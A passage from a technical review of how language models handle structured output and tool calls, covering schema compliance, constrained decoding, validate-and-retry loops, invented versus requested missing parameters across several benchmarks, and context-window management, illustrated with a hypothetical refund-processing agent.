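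Singh and colleagues write that 17% to 31% of values were wrong even in models that satisfied the schema more than 97% of the time, but their results support a range of 17% to 25% for those models. The 31% figure comes from GPT-OSS-20B, which satisfied the schema only 85.8% of the time. The scoring counts every value in an invalid output as wrong. In GPT-OSS-20B's valid outputs alone, roughly 19% of values were wrong.

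Some of these errors are only differences in wording or order. An answer of "United States" scores zero if the expected value is "American", and correct list items score zero if they are in the wrong order. With partial credit for matching words, GLM-4.7 scored 88% instead of 83%.

The results were far worse on meeting transcripts, where the best model got 23.7% of values right. In one meeting the target market was people aged 15 to 35, but a model wrote "25 to 35", an error no schema would catch. The refund shop's agent could similarly write $45 instead of $54, so the shop's software should compare the amount with the order as well as check the format.

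### What a code fence can hide

Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, studied the failures themselves. Nine OpenAI and Anthropic models answered questions in three stages: they identified the people or things involved, gathered facts about them and wrote an answer. Each stage had its own schema in the prompt, and Verma did not use constrained decoding. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed:

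| Type of failure | Failures | Share |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Code fence around the JSON | 681 | 60.5% |
| Text or list outside its length limits | 263 | 23.4% |
| Identifier that does not match the required pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| Schema returned instead of a record | 38 | 3.4% |
| Text before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value not on the list of allowed values | 8 | 0.7% |
| Unparseable JSON | 1 | 0.1% |

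Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for 878 of the failures. The failure rate is 28.2% with this model and 9.3% without it, so the table mostly reflects Haiku 4.5's failures. The three GPT-5.6 models and Claude Opus 4.8 each failed in at most about 5% of attempts.

Removing the code fence fixed only 327 of the 681 fenced outputs (48.0%). The other 354 broke a second rule, nearly always a length limit. The share fixed differed greatly between models, at 90% for Claude Sonnet 5 (37 of 41) but only 45% for Haiku 4.5.

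Models with similar failure rates can need different fixes. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o all failed in 14% to 16% of attempts. When they failed, GPT-4o-mini mostly wrote identifiers that broke the required pattern, Sonnet 4.6 mostly wrote text that was too long, and GPT-4o mostly returned the schema itself. For Sonnet 4.6, the limits were only slightly too tight. In one field with a limit of 250 characters, its overlong texts ran from 251 to 315 characters. When Verma checked the same outputs against higher limits, all 18 of its length failures disappeared.

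Verma's table lists no failures as missing required fields, which is surprising given how often models leave things out in other studies. This is partly because each failure gets only one label, and the labels for code fences and returned schemas take precedence. A returned schema lacks the required fields too, and an earlier version of Verma's classifier labelled such outputs as missing fields. Verma also found one code-fenced output with a missing field.

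The other studies count omissions differently. In Ferguson and colleagues' tests, 41 of the 103 invalid outputs were empty. Singh and colleagues measure the share of expected values that appear in the output at all. On the encyclopaedia passages, the models supplied 85% to 99.6% of them, again counting invalid outputs as zero. In valid outputs alone, every model supplied about 99% or more.

Omissions were more common with the long meeting transcripts. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-32B satisfied the schema 96.5% of the time but supplied only 76% of the expected values. This is possible because a schema usually accepts a list of any length. If a model reports only three of a meeting's five decisions, no required field is missing. Verma's result of zero therefore shows that models rarely drop a required field from a small schema, but not that their records are complete.

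### Constrained decoding step by step

To see how constrained decoding works, suppose a schema has a single field, "decision", whose value must be "approve", "refuse" or "escalate". For simplicity, assume each of these words is one token.

1. Before the model starts, the software turns the schema into a grammar that determines which tokens may come next at any point.
2. The model gives every possible first token a probability, perhaps 60% for "Here" and 40% for an opening bracket. The grammar allows only the bracket, so the software sets the probability of "Here" to zero and the model writes the bracket.
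3. The grammar leaves no choice until the output reads `{"decision": "`.
4. The model now gives "approve" 50%, "partly" 30%, "refuse" 15% and "escalate" 5%. The software blocks "partly" and rescales the rest to add up to 100%, which gives "approve" 71%, "refuse" 21% and "escalate" 7%.
5. After the chosen word, the grammar allows only the closing quotation mark and bracket, and then the output ends.

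The rescaling in step 4 follows a simple formula. If Z is the total probability of all allowed tokens (here 0.70), then:

new probability of an allowed token = old probability / Z

The record is valid whichever word the model picks. But the model assigned a 30% probability to a partial refund, and the software has moved most of that to full approval. If the shop wants a manager to handle partial refunds, the agent is now more likely to write a valid record with the wrong decision. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) identifies wrong answers that fit the schema as the main concern with small models.

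### How far constrained decoding helps

Constrained decoding works very well on small schemas. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without constraints, only 8 of 70 outputs failed to satisfy the schema, and the success rate ranged from 79% to 100% depending on the model. With either of two constrained-decoding programs, every output satisfied the schema.

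The grammar also eliminated some wrong values. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, but they wrote the correct numbers when the grammar required numbers.

Constrained decoding did not make a model complete steps it had skipped. One task required two tool calls, a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search, with or without constraints, because the schema accepted a list with a single call. A stricter schema could have forced a second call but could not have ensured that it was useful. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under one of the programs, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

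With large schemas, constrained decoding can reduce the number of valid outputs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer it as a "structured output" mode. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated their whole experiment with this mode, valid outputs fell from 107 of 210 (51%) to 77 (37%), and there were still none for the financial reports.

Most of this drop came from one schema. Each provider supports only some features of the schema language and may refuse a schema that is too complex. All three providers rejected the résumé schema, which had produced 26 valid outputs when it was given as text in the prompt. On the remaining documents, valid outputs fell only from 81 to 77. The structured mode helped on research papers, where GPT-5.2's share of correct fields rose from 6% to 51%. The Claude models lost the most, with only five valid outputs each.

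GPT-5's accuracy on credit agreements fell from 87% to 70% when its output had to follow a grammar. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following the grammar may leave the model less capacity for reading the document. However, they also moved the schema from the prompt into a separate setting, and that change could have caused the drop.

Singh and colleagues tested three models on the meeting transcripts with and without schema enforcement, keeping the prompt the same. With enforcement on, schema compliance rose by almost 10 percentage points for two Gemini models but fell from 87% to 81% for GPT-5.4. The share of correct values changed by at most 3.3 points. True constrained decoding should not reduce compliance unless something else goes wrong. One possible cause of GPT-5.4's drop is truncation, because outputs were limited to 2,048 tokens.

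An operator should therefore test a provider's structured mode on its own schema. The provider is unlikely to reject a schema as small as the refund record's, but a form with hundreds of fields may need several smaller schemas.

### Does a fixed format harm reasoning?

Tam, Wu and colleagues started a long dispute with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), which reported that models reason worse when they have to answer in a fixed format. They compared free text with JSON and similar formats on tasks such as school mathematics and joining the last letters of four names. Stricter formats generally gave worse results, though JSON sometimes gave better ones on classification tasks, where the model picks an answer from a list.

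Some of the decline came from the order of the fields. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model had to answer before writing out its reasoning.

In November 2024, .txt, a company that develops software for constrained decoding, published a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt pointed out that Tam and colleagues had used different prompts for free text and JSON. One JSON prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, describing the fields or mentioning JSON. Kurt reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and constrained output scored one to four percentage points higher than unconstrained. The company has an obvious interest in this result, and the differences are small, but the criticism of the prompts is sound.

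Asking a model for a format could lower its accuracy, and so could constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the two effects separately in six open models. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and adding constrained decoding with the same prompt lowered it by another 1.6. Three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format and often improved.

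*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) seems to contradict this. On hard mathematics problems, Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 88.7% with free reasoning to 52.5% with JSON. But the JSON format was unusually demanding. It required a restatement of the problem, the known values, the approach, and a solution with a check at each step. Many answers hit the token limit, and Fan attributes most of the decline to this truncation. A higher output limit would help.

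Truncation explains only part of Fan's results. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 percentage points even when the limit was high enough to prevent truncation, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost nothing on the same problems. On harder competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a difference of seven answers out of 133. Fan concludes that requiring a format does harm when a problem is already close to the hardest the model can solve.

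In one of Fan's tests, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 10% when it had to submit its answer through a tool call, because it filled in the arguments without reasoning first. An agent harness that forces a tool call at every step could have the same effect on a model that does not reason before it answers.

The latest reply, *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), supports constrained decoding with a proof that it cannot lower the chance of a correct answer if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the schema allows that answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, and by the formula above, constrained decoding divides each of these by a Z of at most 1, so no valid answer becomes less likely. The relative odds of two valid answers can still change, because their tokens may be divided by different values of Z.

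The proof does not cover reasoning that the model writes inside the JSON, since the constraint may change that reasoning. In tests on models with up to 32 billion parameters, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained output when the prompt and format were the same. Reasoning inside JSON could still do worse than free reasoning. On the last-letter task, Qwen3.5-9B scored 77% when it reasoned inside JSON. It scored 87% when it reasoned freely and a second model extracted the answer, and 90% when that second step used constrained decoding. Part of the gain from 87% to 90% came from a rule that the answer must have exactly four letters, which excludes many wrong answers.

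The disagreement is now fairly narrow. Lee and colleagues found that blocking tokens slightly reduced accuracy in open models and Nguyen and colleagues did not, but both attribute most of the loss to the prompt and the format. They and Fan also agree that the remedy is to let the model reason before it starts the structured part. In Fan's tests, this recovered 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy for the two weaker models. A second request can do the formatting, or the model can switch to structured output within one answer. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) had proposed such a switch in January, in which constrained decoding starts only when the model produces a particular token. The refund agent could reason about the case in plain text and then use constrained decoding only for the three-field record.

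### Validate-and-retry

Constrained decoding can't enforce every rule. For example, a schema may be unable to express that a refund must not exceed the price of the order. Developers therefore usually also have the harness validate the output and retry if it fails. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the harness stops or passes the case to a person.

The error message in each retry matters because without it a model may repeat its mistake. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a guide to combining models with fixed rules, notes that a model at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token, gives the same reply to the same request. The guide recommends stating the error in the retry and stopping the retries if the model repeats itself.

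*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) says a good error message gives the location of the problem, what the program found there and what it expected. In a small test on 15 games, raising the limit from four to eight calls brought no further improvement with raw error output, but a Llama model given structured feedback kept improving up to six calls. Plain sentences with the same information worked nearly as well as labelled fields. *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026) describes a similar loop for medical records. Its error message lists each faulty field and the rule it broke, so the model can correct those fields without rewriting everything.

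Verma allowed up to three retries per stage. Each run had three stages, so a run without errors took three attempts.

| Model | First attempts valid | Runs completed | Attempts per completed run |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 475 | 142 of 166 | 9.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 187 of 246 | 82 of 82 | 3.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 185 of 210 | 69 of 70 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 240 of 252 | 84 of 84 | 3.15 |
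| GPT-5.6 Sol | 237 of 246 | 82 of 82 | 3.11 |

The last column includes attempts from runs that never finished. Across all nine models, the average was 4.22 attempts per completed run.

With retries, the models other than Haiku 4.5 eventually corrected 228 of the 229 stages where the first attempt had failed. The exception was a GPT-4o-mini run that broke a rule that appeared in the error messages but not in the original prompt.

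Haiku 4.5's results show how an error message can mislead a model. Haiku 4.5 put a code fence around all 475 of its first attempts. The parser stopped at the fence, so the error message identified only invalid JSON as the problem, even when a text inside was also too long. The model dropped the fence within two retries, but by then it had few attempts left to fix the length. All 24 stages that ran out of retries ended on a length violation, and in 23 of them the model had received the length error only once.

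Overall, 354 of 1,101 retry messages (32%) reported only a parsing error even though the record also broke another rule. Verma suggests removing the code fence before checking the record, so that the first message reports the other broken rule. This is sensible and easy to do, but Verma did not test it. Every retry included an error message, so the study can't show how much the message helped compared with retrying without one.

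Retries do nothing for errors that the checker cannot see, such as a wrong amount in a valid record.

Retrying large records uses a lot of context. A financial report in Ferguson and colleagues' format takes about 24,400 tokens, so four attempts would fill almost half of a 200,000-token window if the failed ones stay in the history. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) proposes splitting the work into stages. The model first decides whether the text contains a given kind of record, then which fields are present, and finally what their values are. The harness can then retry a single value without regenerating the whole record. However, a model working on one field at a time may miss contradictions between fields.

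## Experiments with missing information in the instructions

Retrying can restore a field that the model dropped, but it can't supply a value the user never gave. In experiments, models often guess such values when they should ask the user, and many of the guesses pass every format check.

### One missing date, five responses

Suppose the refund shop adds a tool that books a courier to collect faulty goods. Each booking requires an order number and a date. A customer gives the order number and writes "Please send someone to pick up the broken kettle", but mentions no date. The agent can respond in five ways:

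| Response | Result of the schema check | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the customer | No call to check | The case waits for a reply |
| Look the date up, e.g. in the customer's delivery preferences | Pass | The courier comes on a suitable day if the preferences are current |
| Invent a date | Pass | The courier may find nobody at home, and the log shows no error |
| Send an empty value | Depends on the schema | The harness retries, or the courier company receives a booking without a date |
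| Omit the field | Fail | The harness retries or passes the case to a person |

An empty value fails validation if the schema requires the date to match a pattern, but passes if the schema requires only text. Labelling the field as a date may not prevent empty values from passing, since many validators ignore such labels by default.

Strict format rules prevent the responses that would cause a visible error when information is missing. Suppose a booking agent doesn't have the date a customer wants. Constrained decoding blocks any output that omits the date, and with a date pattern it also blocks an empty value. If the harness also forces a call to the booking tool, the agent can't ask the customer for the date and has to invent one.

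Validate-and-retry can have the same effect. The harness retries until a call passes validation, and if the model has no real date, only a call with an invented one can pass. Suppose the model omits the date 80% of the time and invents one 20% of the time. Then 20% of these bookings go through with a false date if there are no retries, rising to 49% (1 − 0.8^3) with two retries, assuming independent attempts. The true figure could be higher, because an error message about the missing date may encourage the model to make one up.

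Wrong values can also be the main fault when nothing is missing. In *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used a mode that enforces an output schema to write test scenarios with tool calls. In the imperfect scenarios, inaccurate argument values were the most common fault by a margin of four or five to one. A test that compares only tool names would miss these errors.

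### The Berkeley tests

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used benchmark for tool calls. Leading models do very well on its single-turn tests and worse on long tasks with several steps. Four of the 17 task types that EvalScope's *BFCL-v3* lists are multi-turn:

- **Base:** the user gives all the necessary information, and all the tools are available.
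- **Missing parameter:** one message lacks a value that a tool needs, and a later message supplies it.
- **Missing function:** a tool that the agent needs becomes available only in a later turn.
- **Long context:** the simulated services contain a large amount of irrelevant data.

*Failure makes the agent stronger* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark scores each set of 200 conversations. The benchmark runs the model's calls, then checks the responses and the state of the simulated services after each turn. A conversation counts as correct only if every turn passes, and a run that reaches 20 tool steps fails.

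Wizwand's *Function Calling on BFCL Multi-turn V4* collects results from papers. These are from April 2026:

| Model | Base | Missing function | Missing parameter | Long context |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| AgenticQwen-30B-A3B | 60.0% | 52.0% | 29.0% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 58.5% | 47.5% | 35.0% | 54.0% |
| AgenticQwen-8B | 56.0% | 47.5% | 33.5% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 43.0% | 30.5% | 33.0% |
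| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.0% | 14.0% | 28.0% | 45.5% |

For four of the five models, a missing parameter did more harm than a missing tool or a long context. Qwen3-235B-A22B passed 35.0% of conversations with a missing parameter and 58.5% of those without one. If the missing parameter adds a difficulty independent of the others, the model overcame it about 60% of the time (35.0 / 58.5). By the same calculation, AgenticQwen-30B-A3B, the best model on the base set, overcame it only 48% of the time.

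The user's messages are scripted, so the missing value arrives whether or not the model asks for it. A model can pass by waiting, even if it asks a confusing question or none. The test therefore measures how well models avoid acting too early, but provides little evidence of how well they ask for missing information.

All five models are Qwen models run without extended reasoning, so they don't represent the best models of late 2026. LLM Stats' *BFCL_v3_MultiTurn Leaderboard* lists MiniMax M2.5 at 76.8% across the multi-turn tests, compared with Qwen3-235B-A22B's average of 48.8%, but it doesn't give a separate score for missing parameters.

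The leaderboard's overall score is an even weaker measure of how models handle missing parameters. According to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, the multi-turn tests make up 30% of the score in version 4. If the four multi-turn sets still count equally, missing parameters account for 7.5%. A model could then fail every conversation with missing parameters and still score 92.5%. The highest score among the 56 entries in October 2026 was 77.5%.

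### Inventing a value or asking for it

*Learning to Ask* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) is an influential early study of missing arguments. Ten volunteers wrote 1,000 requests for 100 real web services, and the researchers sorted the faulty ones by type. Of the faulty requests, 56% lacked key information, such as the time for an alarm. Another 17% contained errors, 15% asked for something the tools could not do, and 11% were ambiguous.

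The team then built a benchmark, NoisyToolBench, by introducing the same kinds of fault into 200 clear instructions. When an instruction lacked information, models working step by step asked the right question between 0% (o3-mini) and 74% (GPT-4) of the time. The researchers observed that models tend to make up the missing argument, which they attribute to training on next-token prediction, but they did not test this explanation. Their scores measure how often a model failed to ask, but not how often it invented a value instead of leaving it out.

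A later review, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), lists missing or invented parameters among the recurring failures in 27 papers. NoisyToolBench is one of its main sources for this, so the review is only partly independent confirmation.

Newer models take the initiative more often, but not reliably. *π-Bench* (May 2026) tests this on 100 office tasks for five simulated users, such as a pharmacist and a law trainee. Each task starts with a short request and has hidden requirements, 524 in total, which may include a file-naming convention from an earlier session. Every requirement ends in one of three ways:

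- **Completed:** the agent meets it without the user stating it.
- **Inferred:** the agent asks about it, and the user answers.
- **Provided:** the agent does neither, so the user has to bring it up.

The proactivity score is the share of requirements in the first two groups:

proactivity = (completed + inferred) / all hidden requirements

A separate completeness score measures how much of the finished work is correct. These are the results for five of the nine models:

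| Model | Proactivity | Completeness |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 58.4% | 52.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1% | 61.6% |

Even the best model left the user to raise a third of the requirements. Kimi K2.5 left more than half of them to the user but still produced fairly complete work, because the simulated user eventually supplies everything the agent missed. The refund agent works through its queue overnight with nobody to supply what it misses, so its results would probably depend much more on how proactive it is. GPT-5.4 also played the user and graded part of the work, so the results may favour its own style.

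Some of the missing information was in earlier sessions. When the researchers removed those sessions, proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 percentage points, while completeness fell by only 2.5 points. An agent may therefore need more help from users after a summary drops their old preferences, even if the finished work hardly changes.

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, June 2026) tests agents on 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. The agent can question a simulated user who has limited knowledge. In one task, the agent has to complete an application for a DS-2019, a US exchange-visitor form, but the financial evidence is missing. In weaker runs, the agent submitted an incomplete application instead of asking for the evidence. The form's software evidently accepted it, so nothing forced the agent to notice the gap.

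Only six of the tasks test whether an agent asks for information when it should. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 52.0% partial credit on them and GPT-5.5 averaged 43.1%. The difference adds up to about half the credit for one task, so it is weak evidence that Opus 4.7 is better at asking. The scores also include parts of each task unrelated to the missing information. Both studies predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

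### Calls made before their inputs exist

Sometimes the user has provided enough information, but the agent calls a tool before it has obtained that tool's input. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests planning with travel tools, each of which accepts only a particular type of data that an earlier tool produces. An agent has to establish the user's preferences before it can search for options, and search before it can filter them.

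Agents sometimes passed invalid parameters or called tools that were not yet accessible, and the study describes the latter as the most severe of these failures. On tasks with five steps, the share of invalid calls was as follows:

| Model | Invalid calls | Tasks completed |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.01% | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4o | 20.0% | 90.3% |
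| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21.3% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% | 63.3% |

The share of invalid calls also includes misspelt tool and parameter names, so the rate of premature calls alone is unclear. GPT-4o still completed 90% of tasks, although a fifth of its calls were invalid. In this setting, most invalid calls wasted steps but did not make the task fail, because the agent could go back and get the missing input.

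Developers can use the same design to expose invented values. The courier tool could accept only a slot number that a separate availability lookup has returned. An invented slot number would then almost always fail, whereas a tool that accepted dates would let an invented date pass. The agent could still choose a real slot that doesn't suit the customer.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

An agent that asks a good question gets the missing detail one or more turns later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found that models use late details much less reliably than details in the first message. The researchers split 600 complete instructions into pieces with one detail each. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task in more than 200,000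 conversations.

In one kind of task, which used data from the Berkeley leaderboard, the model had to write the correct tool calls:

| Model | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7% | 98.5% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 98.1% | 36.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4% | 96.0% | 33.3% |
| o3 | 89.8% | 91.5% | 60.2% |

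The middle column shows that splitting and rewording the instructions did not cause the decline. Across all models and tasks, performance was 95% of the original when all the pieces came in one message, but fell by 39% on average when they came one per turn.

Most of this loss came from inconsistency. A model's score in its best runs on an instruction fell by only 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed a full solution too early, guessed the missing details, and then kept parts of that solution even when the user contradicted them. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

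Revealing one detail per turn makes the test harder than most real conversations, and the models date from early 2025 or before. But the simulated user always supplied every detail eventually, and a real customer might not.

Repeating earlier details recovers part of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with the complete instruction and 59.1% with one piece per turn. Its score rose to 65.3% when the user repeated all previous details in every message and to 76.6% when the user restated them once at the end, but a real user doesn't know in advance which message will be the last. Laban and colleagues estimate that repetition in every turn recovers 15–20% of the loss. Calculated from their scores, the recovery is 18% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini.

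Starting again with all the details in one message may work better, because it removes the model's early mistakes from the context. After the customer names a date, for example, the harness could open a new request with the original email, the date and the relevant rules. This resembles the condition in which models kept 95% of their original performance, although no model in that test had to recover from an earlier attempt.

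### How a missing field uses up context

Retries for a missing value can also shorten a run. Suppose 20 of the refund agent's calls each lack a value that nobody has supplied. The harness retries each call twice, and every retry adds 1,500 tokens of reasoning, arguments and error text to the history:

20 calls × 2 retries × 1,500 tokens = 60,000 tokens

An average step adds 4,300 tokens, so the retries use as much context as 14 steps. This leaves room for 26 of the original 40 steps in a 200,000-token window, and the agent closes five cases instead of eight. If a question and its answer together take 400 tokens, asking for all 20 values would use 8,000 tokens, or about two steps.

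These figures are invented, and measurements of the effect are scarce. NoisyToolBench comes closest to measuring it, because it counts every inference, question and tool call as a step. The table shows the average number of steps for instructions that lacked information. In "tree search", the agent explores alternative sequences of calls and returns to an earlier point when one fails.

| Model and method | Without a prompt to ask | With a prompt to ask |
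| --- | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-4, step by step | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| o3-mini, step by step | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4, tree search | 84.0 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, tree search | 59.1 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, tree search | 750.8 | 445.2 |

When a value was missing from the instructions, GPT-4 took an average of 84 steps with tree search, which kept trying alternatives, but only four when it worked step by step. A few very long runs may account for the high average. Step counts measure wasted work better than lost context, because a tree search doesn't have to keep every abandoned branch in the next request.

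Repeated failures can also add to the history in ordinary runs. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of long conversations in which coding agents increasingly repeated failed calls, reread files and wrote redundant summaries. They give no token counts and don't attribute the repetition to missing inputs. To measure the effect of missing inputs, researchers would have to run the same long tasks with and without one required value and compare how much context the failed calls use.

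Operators can limit how much context failed calls use without knowing the exact amount. The harness can stop retrying when a required field is missing and its value isn't in the user's messages or any tool result. It can also delete failed attempts from the history after a call succeeds.

### Asking before acting

As a simple remedy, Wang, Shi and colleagues tested prompting models to check before each tool call whether they had all the information they needed, and to ask the user if they didn't. The table shows the results for instructions that lacked key information, with models working step by step. Each cell gives the rate without the prompt, then with it.

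| Model | Asked the right question | Made the right calls | Gave the right final answer |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-4 | 74% → 94% | 48% → 62% | 32% → 50% |
| GPT-4o | 52% → 90% | 48% → 58% | 34% → 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% → 54% | 26% → 50% | 20% → 50% |
| o3-mini | 0% → 78% | 16% → 54% | 16% → 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% → 80% | 22% → 52% | 16% → 34% |

The prompt made models ask questions more often, but the improvement in their final answers varied. GPT-4o's rate of asking the right question rose by 38 percentage points, while its rate of correct final answers rose by only two. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 instructions per category, so two points would be a single instruction. For o3-mini, the gain in correct final answers was 18 instructions.

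Without the prompt, o3-mini never asked the right question but still made the right calls 16% of the time. The researchers credit its reasoning ability, but some of the missing values may have been easy to guess.

With the prompt, the models also asked needless questions, averaging 0.16 per faulty request for GPT-4, 0.42 for o3-mini and 0.62 for GPT-4o. In tree search, Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 5.3. The evaluation software counted a question as needless if it was not similar enough to the expected one, so some of these questions may have been sensible. On 200 clear instructions, the prompt did not reduce performance.

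Whether a question is worthwhile depends on what a wrong guess would cost. If p is the probability that the agent's guess is right, asking is cheaper on average when:

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Suppose a failed courier visit costs the shop $30 and a question costs $1.50 in delay and annoyance. The agent should ask whenever its guess has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If a wrong guess about the tone of an email costs only $1, the agent should never ask about tone. This rule requires the agent to estimate roughly how likely it is to be wrong, and a model that invents dates may overestimate how likely they are to be right.

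In *π-Bench*, models that took more turns per task tended to have lower proactivity scores. This is partly because each session continued until every hidden requirement was settled, so a requirement the user had to raise could add a turn, as could a question from the model. Fewer turns do not necessarily mean a better experience for the user, because some extra turns come from useful questions. The study therefore treats turn count as a separate measure.

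### Checking inputs before the run

Before the agent starts, the shop could also use an ordinary program to check every case in the queue for an order number and a collection date, and send one message to each customer who left something out. The agent would then have complete cases to work through overnight.

Laban and colleagues' results suggest that giving an agent the complete instruction at the start could help a lot. GPT-4.1 wrote correct tool calls 95% of the time when it had every detail from the beginning, against 63% when the details arrived one by one. The benefit for the refund agent would probably be smaller, because most customers leave out only one or two details, while the experiment initially withheld nearly all of them.

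A check before the run only finds gaps that someone has anticipated, so the agent still needs a way to ask questions during the run. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, the agent has to file an expense claim. A new email arrives while it is working, and it then finds an inconsistency in the supporting documents that only the user can resolve. Similarly, the refund procedure might require a photo of the damage only for certain products, and the agent may not know whether it needs one until it has looked up the order.

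### Allowing an explicit "unknown"

The courier schema could require the date field but accept either a date or the value "unknown". A record with no date field would fail the check, while a record marked "unknown" would pass and go to a person. This is better than making the field optional, because the check still catches cases where the model omits the field.

The model may also choose "unknown" when the date is in its context. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests lack a date. The model marks 90% of these as unknown, but also marks 2% of the 950 requests that do have a date:

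- correct unknowns: 50 × 0.90 = 45
- false unknowns: 950 × 0.02 = 19

Of the 64 records marked "unknown", 19 (about 30%) would then contain a date that the model had missed. In five other cases, the model would still invent a date or leave the field out. These rates are hypothetical, but Eliav's experiments suggest that false "unknown" answers could be a real problem in long contexts, where models often produced answers stating that information was missing when it was in the text.

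The harness can catch some of these errors by searching the customer's messages for a date before it passes the case on. It can also require a source for every date, such as the number of the message that contains it. A program can then check for invented dates by looking for each date in its cited source.

### Training models to diagnose failed calls

Su and colleagues trained three small open models to recover from failed tool calls. They damaged correct sequences of calls by calling a later tool too early, repeating a call, choosing the wrong tool or corrupting the arguments. Another model wrote the resulting error message. The training examples showed a short diagnosis and the corrected call, and reinforcement learning rewarded a model for reproducing both.

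The team tested the models on about 1,000 damaged sequences:

| Model | Repaired at first try | Repaired within five tries |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.1% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before → after training | 0.7% → 4.7% | 6.8% → 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before → after training | 2.4% → 9.3% | 8.0% → 11.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, before → after training | 9.6% → 14.9% | 10.6% → 19.5% |

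Before training, every model repaired fewer than 10% of the failed calls on the first try, whereas nearly all the models in Verma's experiments eventually corrected their format errors. But the tasks were quite different, since Verma's models had to fix records that broke a stated rule and these models had to work out which tool and arguments the task needed. The failures here were also artificial, and the models were small.

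Llama 3.1 8B improved the most with repeated tries, but five tries use more context than one. Prompting it to reflect, without any training, raised its first-try success rate only from 0.7% to 1.5%.

Training also improved results on the Berkeley leaderboard's missing-parameter set. Scores rose from 9.0% to 13.5% for Qwen2.5 7B, from 13.5% to 17.0% for Qwen3 4B and from 4.5% to 5.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. The set has 200 conversations, so these gains amount to about nine, seven and one additional conversations, respectively.

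The small gains are unsurprising, because the training data mostly taught the model to repair calls rather than ask for missing information. Each damaged sequence had a known correct call, so the right response was always to try again with better arguments. When the customer has given no date, the model should instead stop and ask for one. Without examples of failures that the model cannot fix alone, training on repairs could even make it more likely to invent the date.

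## Trials of ways to keep an agent within its context window

In trials, pruning and compaction produce large gains when a run would otherwise exceed the context window. When the history still fits, they make little difference to most models and make some perform worse.

### One harness, five strategies

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness in which they could change one part at a time. They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral Medium 3.5. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. Each model had windows of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens, with five strategies:

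- **No management:** a run that outgrows the window ends with an error.
- **Pruning:** the harness deletes the text of old tool results.
- **Pruning with recall:** the harness also saves the original results, and the agent can fetch them by number.
- **Summarising:** the model summarises older messages.
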